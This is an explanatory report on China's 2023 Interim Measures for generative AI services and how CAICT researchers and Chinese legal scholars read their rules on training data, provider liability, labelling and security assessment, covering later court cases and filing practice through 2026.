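# The CAICT Internet Law Research Center on China's 2023 Generative AI Rules

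## What did the 2023 rules change, and who at CAICT commented on them?

China's rules for generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio and video, took effect on 15 August 2023. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, call them the country's first binding regulation on the subject. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published a draft in April 2023 and took comments for a month. In July, the CAC and six other government bodies issued a softer final text, the Interim Measures.

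The Interim Measures place duties on the "provider", an organisation or person that offers a generative AI service, including through a programming interface that other companies' software can call. Providers must use training data (the text, images and other material from which a model learns) and foundation models (large general models on which companies build their own services) from lawful sources. They are responsible for the content their services generate, and the Measures contain no express safe harbour, a rule that would protect a provider from liability if it acted once it was told of unlawful content. Providers must also label images, video and similar output as AI-generated. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise the public, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm with the CAC (known as algorithm filing).

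The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research academy, studies such rules and has a legal unit called the Internet Law Research Center (the center). CAICT's parent ministry co-signed the Interim Measures, which affects how much independence readers can expect from its commentary.

### From the April draft to the July text

The CAC released the draft on 11 April 2023, and the law firm Han Kun (2023) gave the deadline for comments as 10 May. The later dates come from the notice in the official text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). A CAC executive meeting approved the measures on 23 May, thirteen days after comments closed. The heads of all seven bodies signed them on 10 July, and they were published on 13 July. The final version has 24 articles, up from 21 in the draft.

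Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, attribute the substantial revisions to public feedback. Feedback probably explains some of them, but the six other bodies also had to agree to the text. We cannot tell from the dates how much of the rewriting responded to outside comments and how much resulted from bargaining within the government.

The most visible change was to the rules' scope. Article 2 of the draft applied to anyone who researched, developed or used generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China, which could be read as covering development work itself. The final Article 2 applies to the use of generative AI to provide services to that public. A new paragraph excludes companies, universities, research institutes, cultural bodies and others that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. A bank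 that builds a model only for its own staff therefore falls outside the rules. Not all development work is exempt, though, because Article 7 still governs how providers of public services train their models, long before launch.

In the draft, Article 3 promised state support for home-grown algorithms and frameworks. The drafters moved that promise to Article 6 and added public platforms for training data, shared computing power and the orderly opening of government data. The new Article 3 puts development and security on an equal footing and commits the state to "inclusive and prudent" supervision, graded by type of service. AGORA's English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), renders "inclusive and prudent" as "tolerant and cautious". Both versions mean that regulators leave a new technology some room and intervene with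 care. The phrase imposes little obligation on its own, and Article 16 leaves the responsible departments to write the graded rules.

A similar loosening runs through the general obligations. Han Kun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a line-by-line comparison of the two texts, makes it easy to follow:

- The draft required generated content to be true and accurate. The final Article 4 requires effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability.
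- The draft prohibited content that might disrupt economic or social order. The final text drops that phrase and ties its list to content that laws and administrative regulations forbid.
- The draft told providers to collect users' real identities, citing the Cybersecurity Law, and barred them from profiling users on the basis of what they typed. Both clauses disappeared, although deleting the first could not change the Cybersecurity Law itself.

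Removing the ban on profiling helps providers but takes a protection away from users. The final text still forbids collecting unnecessary personal information.

For violations that no existing statute covered, the draft allowed a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if the provider refused to correct the problem or the case was serious. Article 21 of the Interim Measures dropped this fine. According to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), it also dropped the power to terminate a service, which leaves warnings, public criticism, orders to correct and, at worst, suspension. These changes affect only violations that existing statutes don't cover. Article 21 first directs the authorities to apply the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, and the fines in existing statutes remained available.

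The final rules therefore softened the draft only partly. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes an abrupt turn from a draft with a very strong flavour of control to a text more considerate of innovation. That description fits the changes in scope and penalties, but it fits the political content rules less well, because the prohibitions on subversion, separatism and harm to the national image survived. The final text also added a power. Under Article 20, the CAC is to notify the relevant bodies to take technical measures against a service offered from abroad that breaks the rules.

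### CAICT and its legal center

CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to two outside descriptions. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a profile from a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, calls the academy "subordinate" to the ministry. *Original Source*, a note from the American think tank CSIS, describes it as a research institution at the ministry.

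Besides doing research, CAICT's experts have contributed to legislation such as the Cybersecurity Law and sit on working groups of the national committee for information security standards, according to DigiChina. CAICT also takes part in the official cybersecurity review of network products as a certified technical body. Its senior leaders write articles giving the ministry's view of an industry or technology, and DigiChina reads its white papers partly as the ministry's effort to assert a role against competing centres of power in the party-state.

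The center is a unit of CAICT. Porchlight Books' *Caict*, an undated author note from the bookseller, lists it beside Tencent Research Institute, the policy research unit of the technology company Tencent. According to the note, the center works on law and policy for telecommunications, the internet and big data, and on international rules and market opening under the World Trade Organization. The note also describes the center as advising government departments on legislation and policy and building channels between government and companies. With that brief, the center would have had good reason to form a view of the CAC's draft, but it could just as well have given that view in private.

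CAICT's first Internet Law White Paper, *互联网法律白皮书* (2017), sorted Chinese internet legislation into information services, network security and the management of online society. *互联网法律白皮书* (2018) surveyed the following year's legislation in China and abroad. Both papers cover the center's subject, but CAICT issued them in its own name. This practice makes the center's work hard to trace, because a CAICT legal paper that doesn't name the center may or may not be its work.

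CAICT's tie to the industry ministry affects how much weight its comments deserve at each stage of the rules. In April and May 2023 the draft was the CAC's alone, so a critical comment from CAICT would have been one agency's institute objecting to another agency's text. From July the Interim Measures carried the industry minister's signature. Approval from CAICT after that date is close to a ministry approving its own work and is weak evidence that the rules were good. Criticism deserves more weight, though it may reflect the ministry's interest in industrial growth rather than a detached scholar's judgment. Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, written while the draft was pending, describes how the CAC shared the field with ministries charged with promoting AI, and how the agencies both competed and coordinated.

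CAICT also stood to gain from rules that call for testing. According to the same Future of Privacy Forum analysis, it had just introduced China's first industry standards for assessing generative AI products.

### The record of commentary

A search found no 2023 text on the draft or the Interim Measures published in the center's name or signed by a confirmed member. The search did not cover the CAC's or CAICT's websites, where expert commentaries on new rules might well appear, so this is weak evidence that the center said nothing.

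The closest signed work is a May 2024 essay by Cheng Ying that discusses training data and provider liability. Cheng signs from CAICT's Policy and Economics Research Institute, which has a different name from the Internet Law Research Center. It is unclear whether Cheng also belongs to the center, so the essay's arguments are best credited to Cheng alone.

CAICT's fullest reading of the rules from 2023 is *大模型治理蓝皮报告* (2023), a report on the governance of large models that it published with the Chinese Academy of Sciences in November. The cover lists two units, the Policy and Economics Research Institute and a laboratory for algorithm security at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology. The report credits no individual authors and does not mention the center. It is an institutional document, so readers cannot safely attribute its statements to a particular lawyer.

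The two institutes treat the Interim Measures as an example of "agile governance", an idea they trace to the World Economic Forum in 2018. Under it, regulators set principles, watch the technology closely, act early and adjust as they learn, while companies get room to fix low-risk problems themselves. The argument for it is that older forms of supervision fail with large models because a system that develops on its own is hard to control, its versions change faster than regulators can follow, and its opacity makes it hard to hold anyone to account. On this view, a single check before launch cannot keep up. The institutes cite the Interim Measures as evidence that China already practises agile governance, and they repeat the language of Article 3 almost word for word.

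That is weak support, because a law's statement of its own attitude does not establish how regulators behave under it. Elsewhere in the report, the institutes give reason for doubt when they recommend that the authorities test governance methods in supervised trials in fields such as media, education and medicine, then use the results to build and refine a graded list of models with workable criteria. Much of the grading announced in Article 3 therefore still had to be worked out in November 2023.

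In the report, the institutes also never compare the final text with the April draft, although that comparison would be the most useful one here. They therefore offer no judgment on whether the CAC was right to narrow the scope or drop the fine. They don't ask for amendments to the Interim Measures either. Instead, they propose a general AI law, more detailed standards, and a change to the Copyright Law that would extend fair use (use of a protected work without permission or payment) to text and data mining. This was the comfortable way for the academy to ask for change, since its ministry had signed the measures four months earlier. It may also have been the sensible way, because a departmental regulation cannot rewrite copyright law.

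Other CAICT publications are less relevant to this question. CAICT's *人工智能知识产权法律问题研究报告* (December 2023) comes from a separate unit, the Intellectual Property and Innovation Development Center. It covers copyright in training material and in AI output, and starts from the principle that industrial development comes first. CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) White Paper* (2022) concentrates on applications in online shopping, film and television, and news. It can show what CAICT expected of the technology before the rules existed, but it can't be quoted as a response to them because it predates both ChatGPT and the draft.

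Cheng was also part of a group, with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, that published a draft AI law in 2024, usually called the Scholars' Draft. It competed with the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)*, which a research group had released in August 2023, the month the Interim Measures took effect. Neither proposal is law. Because the Scholars' Draft is a joint text, its clauses are evidence of what its drafters could agree on, but only indirect evidence of what Cheng thought of the 2023 rules, and weaker evidence still of what CAICT thought.

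## How did they read the rules on training data and provider liability?

Between April and July 2023, the CAC revised the rules on training data (Article 7 of the Interim Measures) and responsibility for output (Article 9), relaxing the training-data rules more. Cheng Ying, the CAICT engineer whose 2024 essay is the closest substitute for an interpretation from the center itself, thought Chinese law still created too many obstacles for companies in both areas.

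### Training data

Under the draft, a provider was responsible for the legality of all its training data, including data used in pre-training (the first, large-scale round of learning) and later refinement. The data could not contain anything that infringed intellectual property. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis, Article 7(4) also made the provider guarantee that the data were true, accurate, objective and diverse. The final Article 7 still requires lawful sources and forbids infringing other people's intellectual property rights, but it requires only "effective measures" to improve the data and strengthen those four qualities.

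Models learn from enormous numbers of web pages, some of which are false. Read literally, the draft put a provider in breach as soon as a false page entered its training data. Under the final text, a regulator must consider what the provider did about false pages.

Companies and lawyers had asked for something like this. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they doubted that anyone could ensure authenticity when developers train on open web text and synthetic data, which is generated by software. *A Red Flag?* (Abiri and Huang, 2023) reports similar complaints from a seminar on the draft. Xu Ke, a law professor, said that developers would struggle to show that their pre-training data was legal. He added that individual pieces of data do not correspond directly to individual outputs. Su Yu, of the People's Public Security University, wanted a specific definition of a lawful source. The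 CAC did not provide one, so a provider cannot tell from Article 7 whether it may scrape a public website without permission.

Other scholars favoured strict rules. Abiri and Huang cite Liu Yanhong, an influential criminal lawyer who, like Xu, thought false training data would be difficult or expensive to check. Xu therefore wanted to ask less of companies, but Liu wanted preventive supervision.

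It is also unclear how far the phrase "effective measures" relaxes the requirement. Abiri and Huang argue that where Chinese law uses this phrase, officials often judge effectiveness by results, citing noise-pollution law as an example. On that view, a provider with poor data could be in breach however hard it had tried. Cheng Xiao's (2026) article on AI and defamation, *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任*, treats providers' statutory duties as duties of conduct, so a provider that took the required steps has complied even if the output is still false. Cheng Xiao's reading seems better for training data, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a web-scale dataset is objective, whereas an inspector can measure noise with a meter.

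Cheng Ying's essay, *论人工智能法的立法定位* (2024), one of seven published together on a future AI law, deals with a different problem, the supply of data. She reports that Chinese developers train mostly on foreign open datasets because good domestic ones have been slow to appear. Domestic collections draw mainly on local government portals and the major news sites. She argues that copyright makes it hard to include commercial data or the holdings of CNKI, a large database of Chinese academic papers. She attributes this to surveys but gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how severe the shortage was.

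Her remedy is for the AI law to define when training counts as fair use. A note to the essay gives her conditions:

- The use must be transformative, which in copyright law means roughly that it gives the work a new purpose or character.
- It must not interfere with the normal use of the work.
- It must not unreasonably harm the copyright holder's legitimate interests.

A developer that met these conditions would not need permission or have to pay, but it would have to respect the author's right to be named. Cheng Ying would also relax the rule that a company may use data only for the purpose for which it collected it.

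She supports the proposal with foreign examples that are weaker than she suggests. She writes that American case law leans towards treating training as fair use, but in May 2024 no American court had yet ruled on that defence for a generative model. She describes Japan as freeing training data from copyright limits, but the exception in Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act does not cover uses that would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner. Her EU example is a rule that lets companies in a regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial) reuse personal data without consent, which concerns privacy and has little to do with copyright.

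Fair use would protect a developer that copies a paper, but it would not require CNKI to open its database. The proposal would therefore help more with text that developers can already access than with the collections she says they lack.

CAICT had already asked for a similar exception in its November 2023 report, and the Scholars' Draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), contains one too. It allows developers to train on copyrighted data without permission or payment, under almost the same test, if they mark the source conspicuously. It does not explain how a developer would mark millions of sources. Article 45 of the draft repeats the July wording on data quality but puts the duty on the developer instead of the provider. That helps a company that builds on someone else's model and never sees the training data.

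Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued for the rival Model Law in the same set of essays. Zhou wants the law to establish both fair use and statutory licensing, which lets a developer use a work without permission but requires payment. This goes further than Version 1.0 from the academy's group, which promised only to explore intellectual property systems suited to AI. Zhou does not say which uses would be free, which would be paid, or who would set the price.

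The two proposals differ mainly in who bears the cost. Authors receive nothing for qualifying uses under Cheng Ying's version, whereas developers would pay them under a statutory licence, without having to negotiate with each one. The licence looks fairer to authors, but a small developer might struggle to afford the fees.

### Responsibility for output

Article 5 of the draft held providers responsible as producers of the content their products generated. Article 9 of the final text requires providers to bear, in accordance with law, the responsibility of a "producer of network information content". The Cyberspace Administration of China kept programming interfaces in the definition of a provider, now in Article 22, so a chatbot company and the firm whose model it uses can both be providers.

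Xiong Qi (2025) points out in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* that the new phrase comes from the CAC's 2020 rules on online content. In those rules, it covers anyone who makes, copies or publishes such content. The rules list what producers may not publish and leave compensation for victims to civil law. On a narrow reading, then, Article 9 brings AI companies under the state's content controls but does not settle who pays damages. Abiri and Huang read it more broadly, to mean that a service offered through an interface must accept legal liability if it returns plagiarism or defamation.

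Two scholars suggested ways to limit this burden in 2023. Wang Liming, a civil lawyer who helped draft the Civil Code, opposed strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Abiri and Huang report that he wanted to borrow from medical law, which can reduce liability when the limits of current technique make a flaw unavoidable. In *财经三人谈* (2023), a set of commentaries in the newspaper Huanqiu, Li Aijun called Article 14 something like a safe harbour. The article requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. Li's reading is generous, because Article 14 doesn't promise immunity to a provider that does all this. It is still easier to satisfy than the draft, which gave providers three months to prevent the same content from recurring.

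Cheng Ying's objection is about control. She describes a long supply chain with data suppliers and creators upstream, companies that process text, images and video in the middle, and distribution platforms and consumers downstream. Current legislation, she writes, tends to place liability on the service provider, which in practice has only weak control. (She does not cite Article 9 here.) Putting all the liability on that company would, she argues, discourage innovation and investment. She proposes to:

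- divide liability between the foundation model and those who build on it;
- exempt open-source models, which anyone can download and modify;
- create a notice-and-delete safe harbour;
- spell out what users answer for.

Zhang Linghan similarly argues in her own essay that the party that builds on a foundation model should bear legal liability, and that the model's provider should owe an appropriate duty of care. Her agreement is weak corroboration, because she and Cheng Ying worked on the Scholars' Draft together.

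Their joint text also fits Cheng Ying's argument badly. Under Article 90, the downstream developer, provider or user is liable when its use of a foundation model breaks the law and infringes someone's rights. The model's provider shares that liability only if it knew or should have known of the illegal activity and failed to act. Yet the downstream company often has the least control over how the model works. It can filter answers, choose a different supplier and decide what the chatbot is for, but it usually cannot retrain the model. If weak control is a reason to relieve a company of liability, Article 90 should relieve the downstream company rather than the model's provider. The article does require a contract between the two sides that covers risk and liability, so a downstream company with enough bargaining power could pass some of the cost back to the model's provider.

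The exemption for open-source models makes this problem worse. Han Xuzhi, another member of the drafting group, defends it by arguing that whoever releases such a model cannot effectively restrain what others do with it. That argument is fair for misuse but less persuasive when the fault lies in the model itself, because the company that adopted the model may know little about its training data. The Future of Privacy Forum had already warned that users of open-source models would find it difficult or impossible to fulfil the draft's assessment, retraining and disclosure duties. If the law exempts the original developer, those users bear the whole risk.

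Xiong Qi also argues for a safe harbour, but without new legislation. He finds the Interim Measures inconsistent because Article 22 describes the company as a service provider, while Article 9 treats it as a content producer. He thinks this conflict should not decide copyright cases, because the Measures are public law, which protects national security and the public interest. Courts should instead look at what the platform did. Xiong argues that the platform did not store the infringing work in advance or choose what would appear in the output, and that the user then publishes the result. He therefore likens the platform to a search engine or storage service, and concludes that courts can apply the existing safe harbour by analogy.

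In his view, a platform that steers users towards infringing prompts loses the benefit of the doubt, and one whose model reliably reproduces a protected work in response to a particular prompt should adjust the model. After a valid notice, he thinks the platform should warn users that the output is in dispute and let them contest the complaint.

Cheng Xiao rejects the analogy to search engines for defamation. A search engine passes on what others wrote, but an AI system composes new text, which its developer shapes by choosing data, labelling examples and designing the model. Cheng therefore treats the output as the provider's own act, so the Civil Code's notice rules do not protect the provider. The victim must still prove fault to win damages. A provider that breaches a statutory duty, including one in the Interim Measures, is negligent. Otherwise, the court considers what was technically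 possible at the time.

Xiong judges control by the individual answer, which nobody at the company chose, while Cheng Xiao judges it by the system, which somebody designed. Cheng Xiao has the stronger case on false statements of fact, since an innocent user may have contributed only a question. But his evidence of control concerns the companies that develop models, and he applies the conclusion to all providers, including those that only operate a model someone else built. Cheng Ying's objection is strongest for those operators, and Cheng Xiao's article does not fully answer it.

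### An invented example

Suppose a travel company runs a chatbot on a model that it rents from a larger firm through a programming interface. A customer asks about a guesthouse, and the chatbot replies, falsely, that the owner, Ms Lin, has a conviction for fraud. The customer tells Ms Lin, who complains. (The case is invented.)

| Text or author | The travel company | The model's supplier |
|---|---|---|
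| Interim Measures | Responsible as a content producer; must stop the output, retrain and report | Same duties, if it offers its interface to the public |
| Cheng Ying | Protected if it acts on Ms Lin's notice | Takes a share of liability that she does not specify; exempt if the model is open-source |
| Zhang and colleagues | Liable if it failed its duties under the proposed law | Jointly liable if it knew or should have known of illegal activity and did nothing; exempt if the model is open-source |
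| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, version 1.0 | Liable if it failed its duties, unless it proves it was not at fault | Same |
| Cheng Xiao | Liable if Ms Lin proves fault; no safe harbour | Division between the two companies left open |

The Interim Measures let regulators act against the travel company, but they do not award Ms Lin any money. She would have to sue for that under the Civil Code.

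A notice-and-delete rule also works awkwardly here, because the travel company has no stored post to take down and the chatbot may produce the false sentence again for the next customer. The company could block answers about Ms Lin, but correcting the model would probably fall to the supplier. The safe harbour in Article 87 of the Scholars' Draft fits even less well, because it covers cases where a user wrongs someone by using an AI service, and this customer only asked a question.

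Cheng Xiao's answer would depend largely on details that the other proposals ignore. If Ms Lin had typed the question herself and nobody else had seen the answer, there would ordinarily be no publication and so no defamation. If the chatbot had searched the web and cited a real page that contained the error, the travel company would probably have taken enough care. If the chatbot had cited a page that did not exist, a court could find the company negligent. Xiong's argument would not help either company, because he limits it to copyright.

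### What courts and lawmakers have done since

Courts have had to choose between these positions without a new law. Xiong contrasts two copyright disputes from 2024. The Guangzhou Internet Court held a platform liable partly because it lacked a complaints channel, risk warnings and conspicuous labels, requirements the court drew from the Interim Measures. Xiong thinks this treated the platform as a supplier of content. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that a platform has no automatic duty to review prompts in advance and is liable for helping a user infringe only if it was at fault. An appeal court upheld that judgment. Both platforms still lost, because each court found the precautions inadequate.

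The Hangzhou approach is better for companies in the long run. In a passage that Cheng Xiao quotes with approval, the judges weighed the nature of the service, the state of the technology, the cost of a safer design and the effect of liability on the industry. A provider that can show it took the precautions available at the time is not at fault. This resembles what Wang Liming asked for in 2023, and it partly addresses Cheng Ying's concern about weak control without giving providers a fixed immunity.

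The Beijing Internet Court heard a case in which a man had used an AI tool to turn a woman's profile photograph into sexualised cartoon images and posted one in a group chat they shared. The court described the software as a tool and held him liable for defaming her. The ruling supports Cheng Ying's call to make users answer for deliberate misuse, but it does not help decide who is liable when a model generates a false claim by itself.

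Lawmakers have moved more slowly. The State Council's 2023 work plan included preparing a draft AI law for submission to the national legislature, but China still had no general AI law in December 2026. The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. The law's new Article 20, as Cheng Xiao quotes it, commits the state to developing training-data resources and computing power and to strengthening risk monitoring. The commitment on training data addresses Cheng Ying's complaint about poor datasets, but the quoted paragraph contains no fair-use rule and does not divide liability.

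In April 2026, MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* reported on an article by Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission. MLex found both new priorities and continuity with earlier policy thinking in the article, which Wang based on a 2024 speech. One official's published views are weak evidence of what a bill would contain or when it might appear.

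## How did they read the rules on labelling and security assessment?

Searches found nothing signed by the center or its confirmed staff on either the labelling rule or the security assessment rule. However, Cheng Ying discussed model assessment in her 2024 essay, and Li Qiangzhi, deputy director of her institute at CAICT, discussed the later labelling rules in 2025. Between April and July 2023, the labelling rule barely changed, but the CAC narrowed the security assessment rule to cover fewer services.

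### Labelling

Article 12 of the Interim Measures leaves the details of labelling to the deep synthesis rules. The CAC and two ministries issued those rules in 2022 for face swaps, cloned voices and similar output, and they took effect in January 2023. Article 16 of the draft Measures had imposed the same labelling duty in almost the same words.

To find out what a provider must do, one therefore has to read three articles of the older rules:

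- Article 16 requires providers to add a technical mark that does not interfere with use.
- Article 17 requires a conspicuous label where the content could confuse or mislead the public. It lists services such as chatbots that imitate a person, synthetic voices and realistic virtual scenes.
- Article 18 forbids anyone to delete, alter or hide the marks.

The rules contain no test for when content could confuse the public, so on a broad reading almost any fluent paragraph from a chatbot needs a label. Ten days after the Interim Measures took effect, the national cybersecurity standards committee published voluntary guidelines on how to make visible and hidden labels.

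Binding details on labelling came in 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025), the CAC released the final labelling measures on 14 March together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. Both took effect on 1 September. The measures, reproduced by the Chinese university ZAFU in *9月起施行！网信办发布AI生成合成内容标识办法*, distinguish explicit labels, which users can plainly see or hear, from implicit labels in the file's data. A provider can put the explicit label at the start, the end or a suitable point in the middle of a text, or display a prominent notice beside it. The implicit label records that the content is AI-generated and gives the provider's name or code.

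The explicit label is still compulsory only for services covered by Article 17 of the deep synthesis rules. The 2025 measures specified what a label looks like and where it goes, but kept the vague test of public confusion.

The labelling rules also brought in more parties. In *给人工智能生成合成内容贴上数字标识* (2025), Zou Xiaoxiang of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a chain of duties. The generating service labels the content, the app store checks that the app can do so before listing it, and the platform that spreads the content verifies the label and alerts the public. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. Zou sees this as a move from principles to workable technical rules that interfere as little as possible with people's creative work. He also writes that compliance has become a source of competitive strength for companies rather than an extra burden. That may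 be true of a large platform, but it is harder to believe of a small developer that has to write correct metadata into every type of file it produces.

Li Qiangzhi's *以内容标识化解治理困境，筑牢“人工智能+”行动安全底座* (2025) is just as favourable about the design of the measures, approving of how they divide duties according to each party's part in the risk and its ability to comply. Li is more cautious about implementation, which he thinks depends on the maturity of the technology and on differences between industries and settings. He recommends extending labelling in stages. Since the measures already applied to everyone when he wrote, this looks like a request for patient enforcement, though he does not say so.

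Neither commentary is strong evidence that the measures work. Both appeared on the CAC's WeChat account, and Zou's academy is attached to the CAC. Li wrote less than a week after the labelling system took effect, and he gives no data for his claim that it overcomes the loss of trust that AI content causes. He also observes that people can easily alter and recombine AI content in bulk. This is a particular problem for implicit labels, because a screenshot doesn't keep the original file's metadata.

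### Which services need an assessment?

Li notes that providers must submit material on their labels when they file an algorithm or undergo a security assessment. Article 6 of the draft would have required every provider to submit a security assessment to the CAC and file its algorithm before offering generative AI to the public. The final Article 17 limits both duties to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity".

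That phrase comes from 2018 assessment rules. In Kawashima's account, the rules were part of the CAC's management of online opinion. They covered services such as blogs and chat, and were meant to stop harmful information from spreading and to control the power to mobilise people.

The change narrowed the duty less than it appears to. Lawyers at Han Kun point out in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) that the Interim Measures do not define the phrase, and they turn to the 2018 list, which includes forums, chat rooms, short video, live streaming and mini-programs. They advise reading it broadly. A service may qualify if its audience is open and unspecified, or if users can comment, post or leave messages. Selling only to businesses does not necessarily exempt a service, because a client may offer the tool to the public, for instance as a customer-service bot. A public test with many users may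 also qualify.

On this reading, a general chatbot open to anyone needs a security assessment, as it would have under the April draft. Services that never reach the public are the most clearly exempt, but Article 2 already excludes them. The provider of a narrow public tool, such as one that only removes the background from photographs, has a better argument for exemption than it had under the draft, but that argument relies on an undefined phrase.

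The basis for the assessment also changed. The draft named the 2018 rules, while Article 17 refers to "relevant state provisions". Han Kun's lawyers took this to mean that an assessment might go beyond the 2018 requirements, and in practice assessments later did.

### What a provider has to do

A provider that falls under Article 17 faces several procedures with confusingly similar names. Algorithm filing is the most clearly defined. The provider enters its details in the CAC's online system and, once those are accepted, adds information about the algorithm and the product. It also attaches a self-assessment report and an account of how it meets its responsibilities for algorithm security. Under the 2022 algorithm rules, the provider has to file within ten working days of launch, and the authorities have thirty working days to respond. Han Kun found in 2023 that the process usually took two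 to three months, because officials often asked for corrections.

The company that supplies the underlying technology has to file as well. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) lists this among the duties under the deep synthesis rules.

A security assessment examines whether the company can run the service safely, including its staffing, internal rules, data security, account management and content review. In 2023, three authorities had separate systems. The CAC ran one process, the police received reports under the 2018 rules through their own platform, and the industry ministry had a third system based on telecommunications standards. Han Kun could not tell whether the three would merge.

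The CAC has since built a separate filing system for generative AI services, often called model filing. Article 17 does not name it, but the CAC cites the Interim Measures as its basis. Local CAC offices run a simpler registration for applications that directly call a model someone else has filed.

| Procedure | Who goes through it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | Providers covered by Article 17 | Testing the service and its safeguards, and reporting the results |
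| Algorithm filing | The same providers, and suppliers of deep synthesis technology | Describing the algorithm, its use and its risks in the CAC's system |
| Model filing | Providers whose service does not simply call a filed model | Filing with the national CAC through its local office |
| Registration | Applications that directly call a filed model | Registering with the local CAC office |

The travel company in the earlier example rents its model, so it would normally use registration if its supplier had filed the model. If the supplier had not, as would probably be the case with a foreign model, the company could not register. App stores were already acting on that problem before the Interim Measures took effect. Han Kun reports that on 31 July 2023 a leading store announced it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services because they lacked the necessary licences.

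### Three ways to lighten the burden

Cheng Ying wrote her 2024 essay while this system was still taking shape. She writes that companies widely reported that they could not work out how the assessment of large models related to ethics review, a separate check on whether research and technology follow ethical principles. She thinks the two partly overlap, and wants an AI law to combine them in a single system and specify which regulator is in charge. She does not give an example of a company that had to do the same work twice, so it is hard to know how much of the problem was duplication rather than confusion.

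Her second complaint is that a law that treats all companies alike can give large ones an advantage. She cites surveys, without giving figures, which found that small AI companies generally knew little about the rules. Her argument is persuasive, because much of the filing work is the same for a company with ten employees as for one with ten thousand. She proposes simpler filing with fewer items to register, and help with testing fees and entry to regulatory sandboxes.

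Zhou Hui, writing for the Model Law, would exempt many small providers. A negative list would name the activities that need a permit in advance. For activities not on the list, providers would file only once they had reached a certain number of users, and regulators would supervise them after the event. Companies that only did research and development would not have to file. Zhou prefers this to grading every system by risk, because unclear grades raise companies' costs and make it hard for them to plan. But the essay doesn't specify the activities on the list or the number of users, which would decide most cases.

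Zhang Linghan's proposal for the Scholars' Draft singles out "critical AI", which covers AI used in critical information infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's life, liberty or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of capability. Developers and providers of critical AI would have extra duties on internal organisation, risk assessment, disclosure and emergencies. Others would have lighter duties, though Zhang does not say in the essay whether ordinary providers would still have to file.

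For a small company with a travel chatbot, the differences are considerable:

- Under Cheng Ying's proposal, it would still file, with less paperwork and lower testing costs.
- Under Zhou's, it would file nothing until it had enough users, unless its activity was on the list.
- Under Zhang's, it would escape the extra duties, but it might keep the ordinary ones.

A small company whose software helps doctors choose treatments could fare worse. Zhang's definition would probably make its product critical even if few patients used it, and if Zhou's list included medical AI, the company would need a permit before launch. Cheng Ying also wants closer supervision of high-risk AI, so her concessions to small firms might not help the company much.

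Zhou's plan offers small providers the most relief, but it fits badly with the purpose of Article 17. The CAC wants to check services before they spread if they could shape public opinion, and a new chatbot can gain millions of users in weeks. A threshold based on user numbers would let that chatbot launch unchecked. Cheng Ying's more modest proposal would be easier for the CAC to accept, because it keeps every service of this kind in the system.

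### Assessment in 2025 and 2026

Applications built on other companies' models can use a lighter process, registration, which already does some of what Cheng Ying asked for and is growing quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 filed services and 435 registered applications at the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026, there were 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). New registrations outnumbered new filings by 224 to 133 in September and October. The figures do not show how many applicants were small, how long they waited or how many failed. A running application must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number.

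The tests have become more specific. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that required assessors to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and at least 90% of the answers to pass. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. It could refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer, which stopped providers from passing with a chatbot that refused everything.

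A national standard on basic safety requirements, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and has applied since November 2025. The "GB/T" prefix marks it as recommended. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that such standards are not legally enforceable, but that regulators and companies widely use them to judge compliance. A small provider would therefore be unwise to treat this one as optional.

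In its introduction to *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of the standard, CSET notes that the final version adds detail on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. This conflicts with the fair-use exception that Cheng Ying wanted. CSET's translators doubt how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies release new models so quickly.

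Her request for a unified review has made less progress. The industry ministry helped issue new measures on AI ethics review, which took effect in March 2026. Most AI projects go to the organisation's own ethics committee, but some high-risk ones, including models with a significant impact on public opinion, may also need review by outside experts. A popular chatbot could therefore face both a security assessment and an external ethics review for much the same reason. The two checks have different aims, since ethics review also covers bias and the loss of human control, but the provider has to prepare for both.

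Enforcement has also become more active. In April 2026, the CAC began a national campaign against unlawful AI applications, targeting missing filings, weak security review and missing labels, among other violations. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products by July. That is over six times the number of services and applications on the CAC's lists three months later, although the total does not separate missing filings from other violations.
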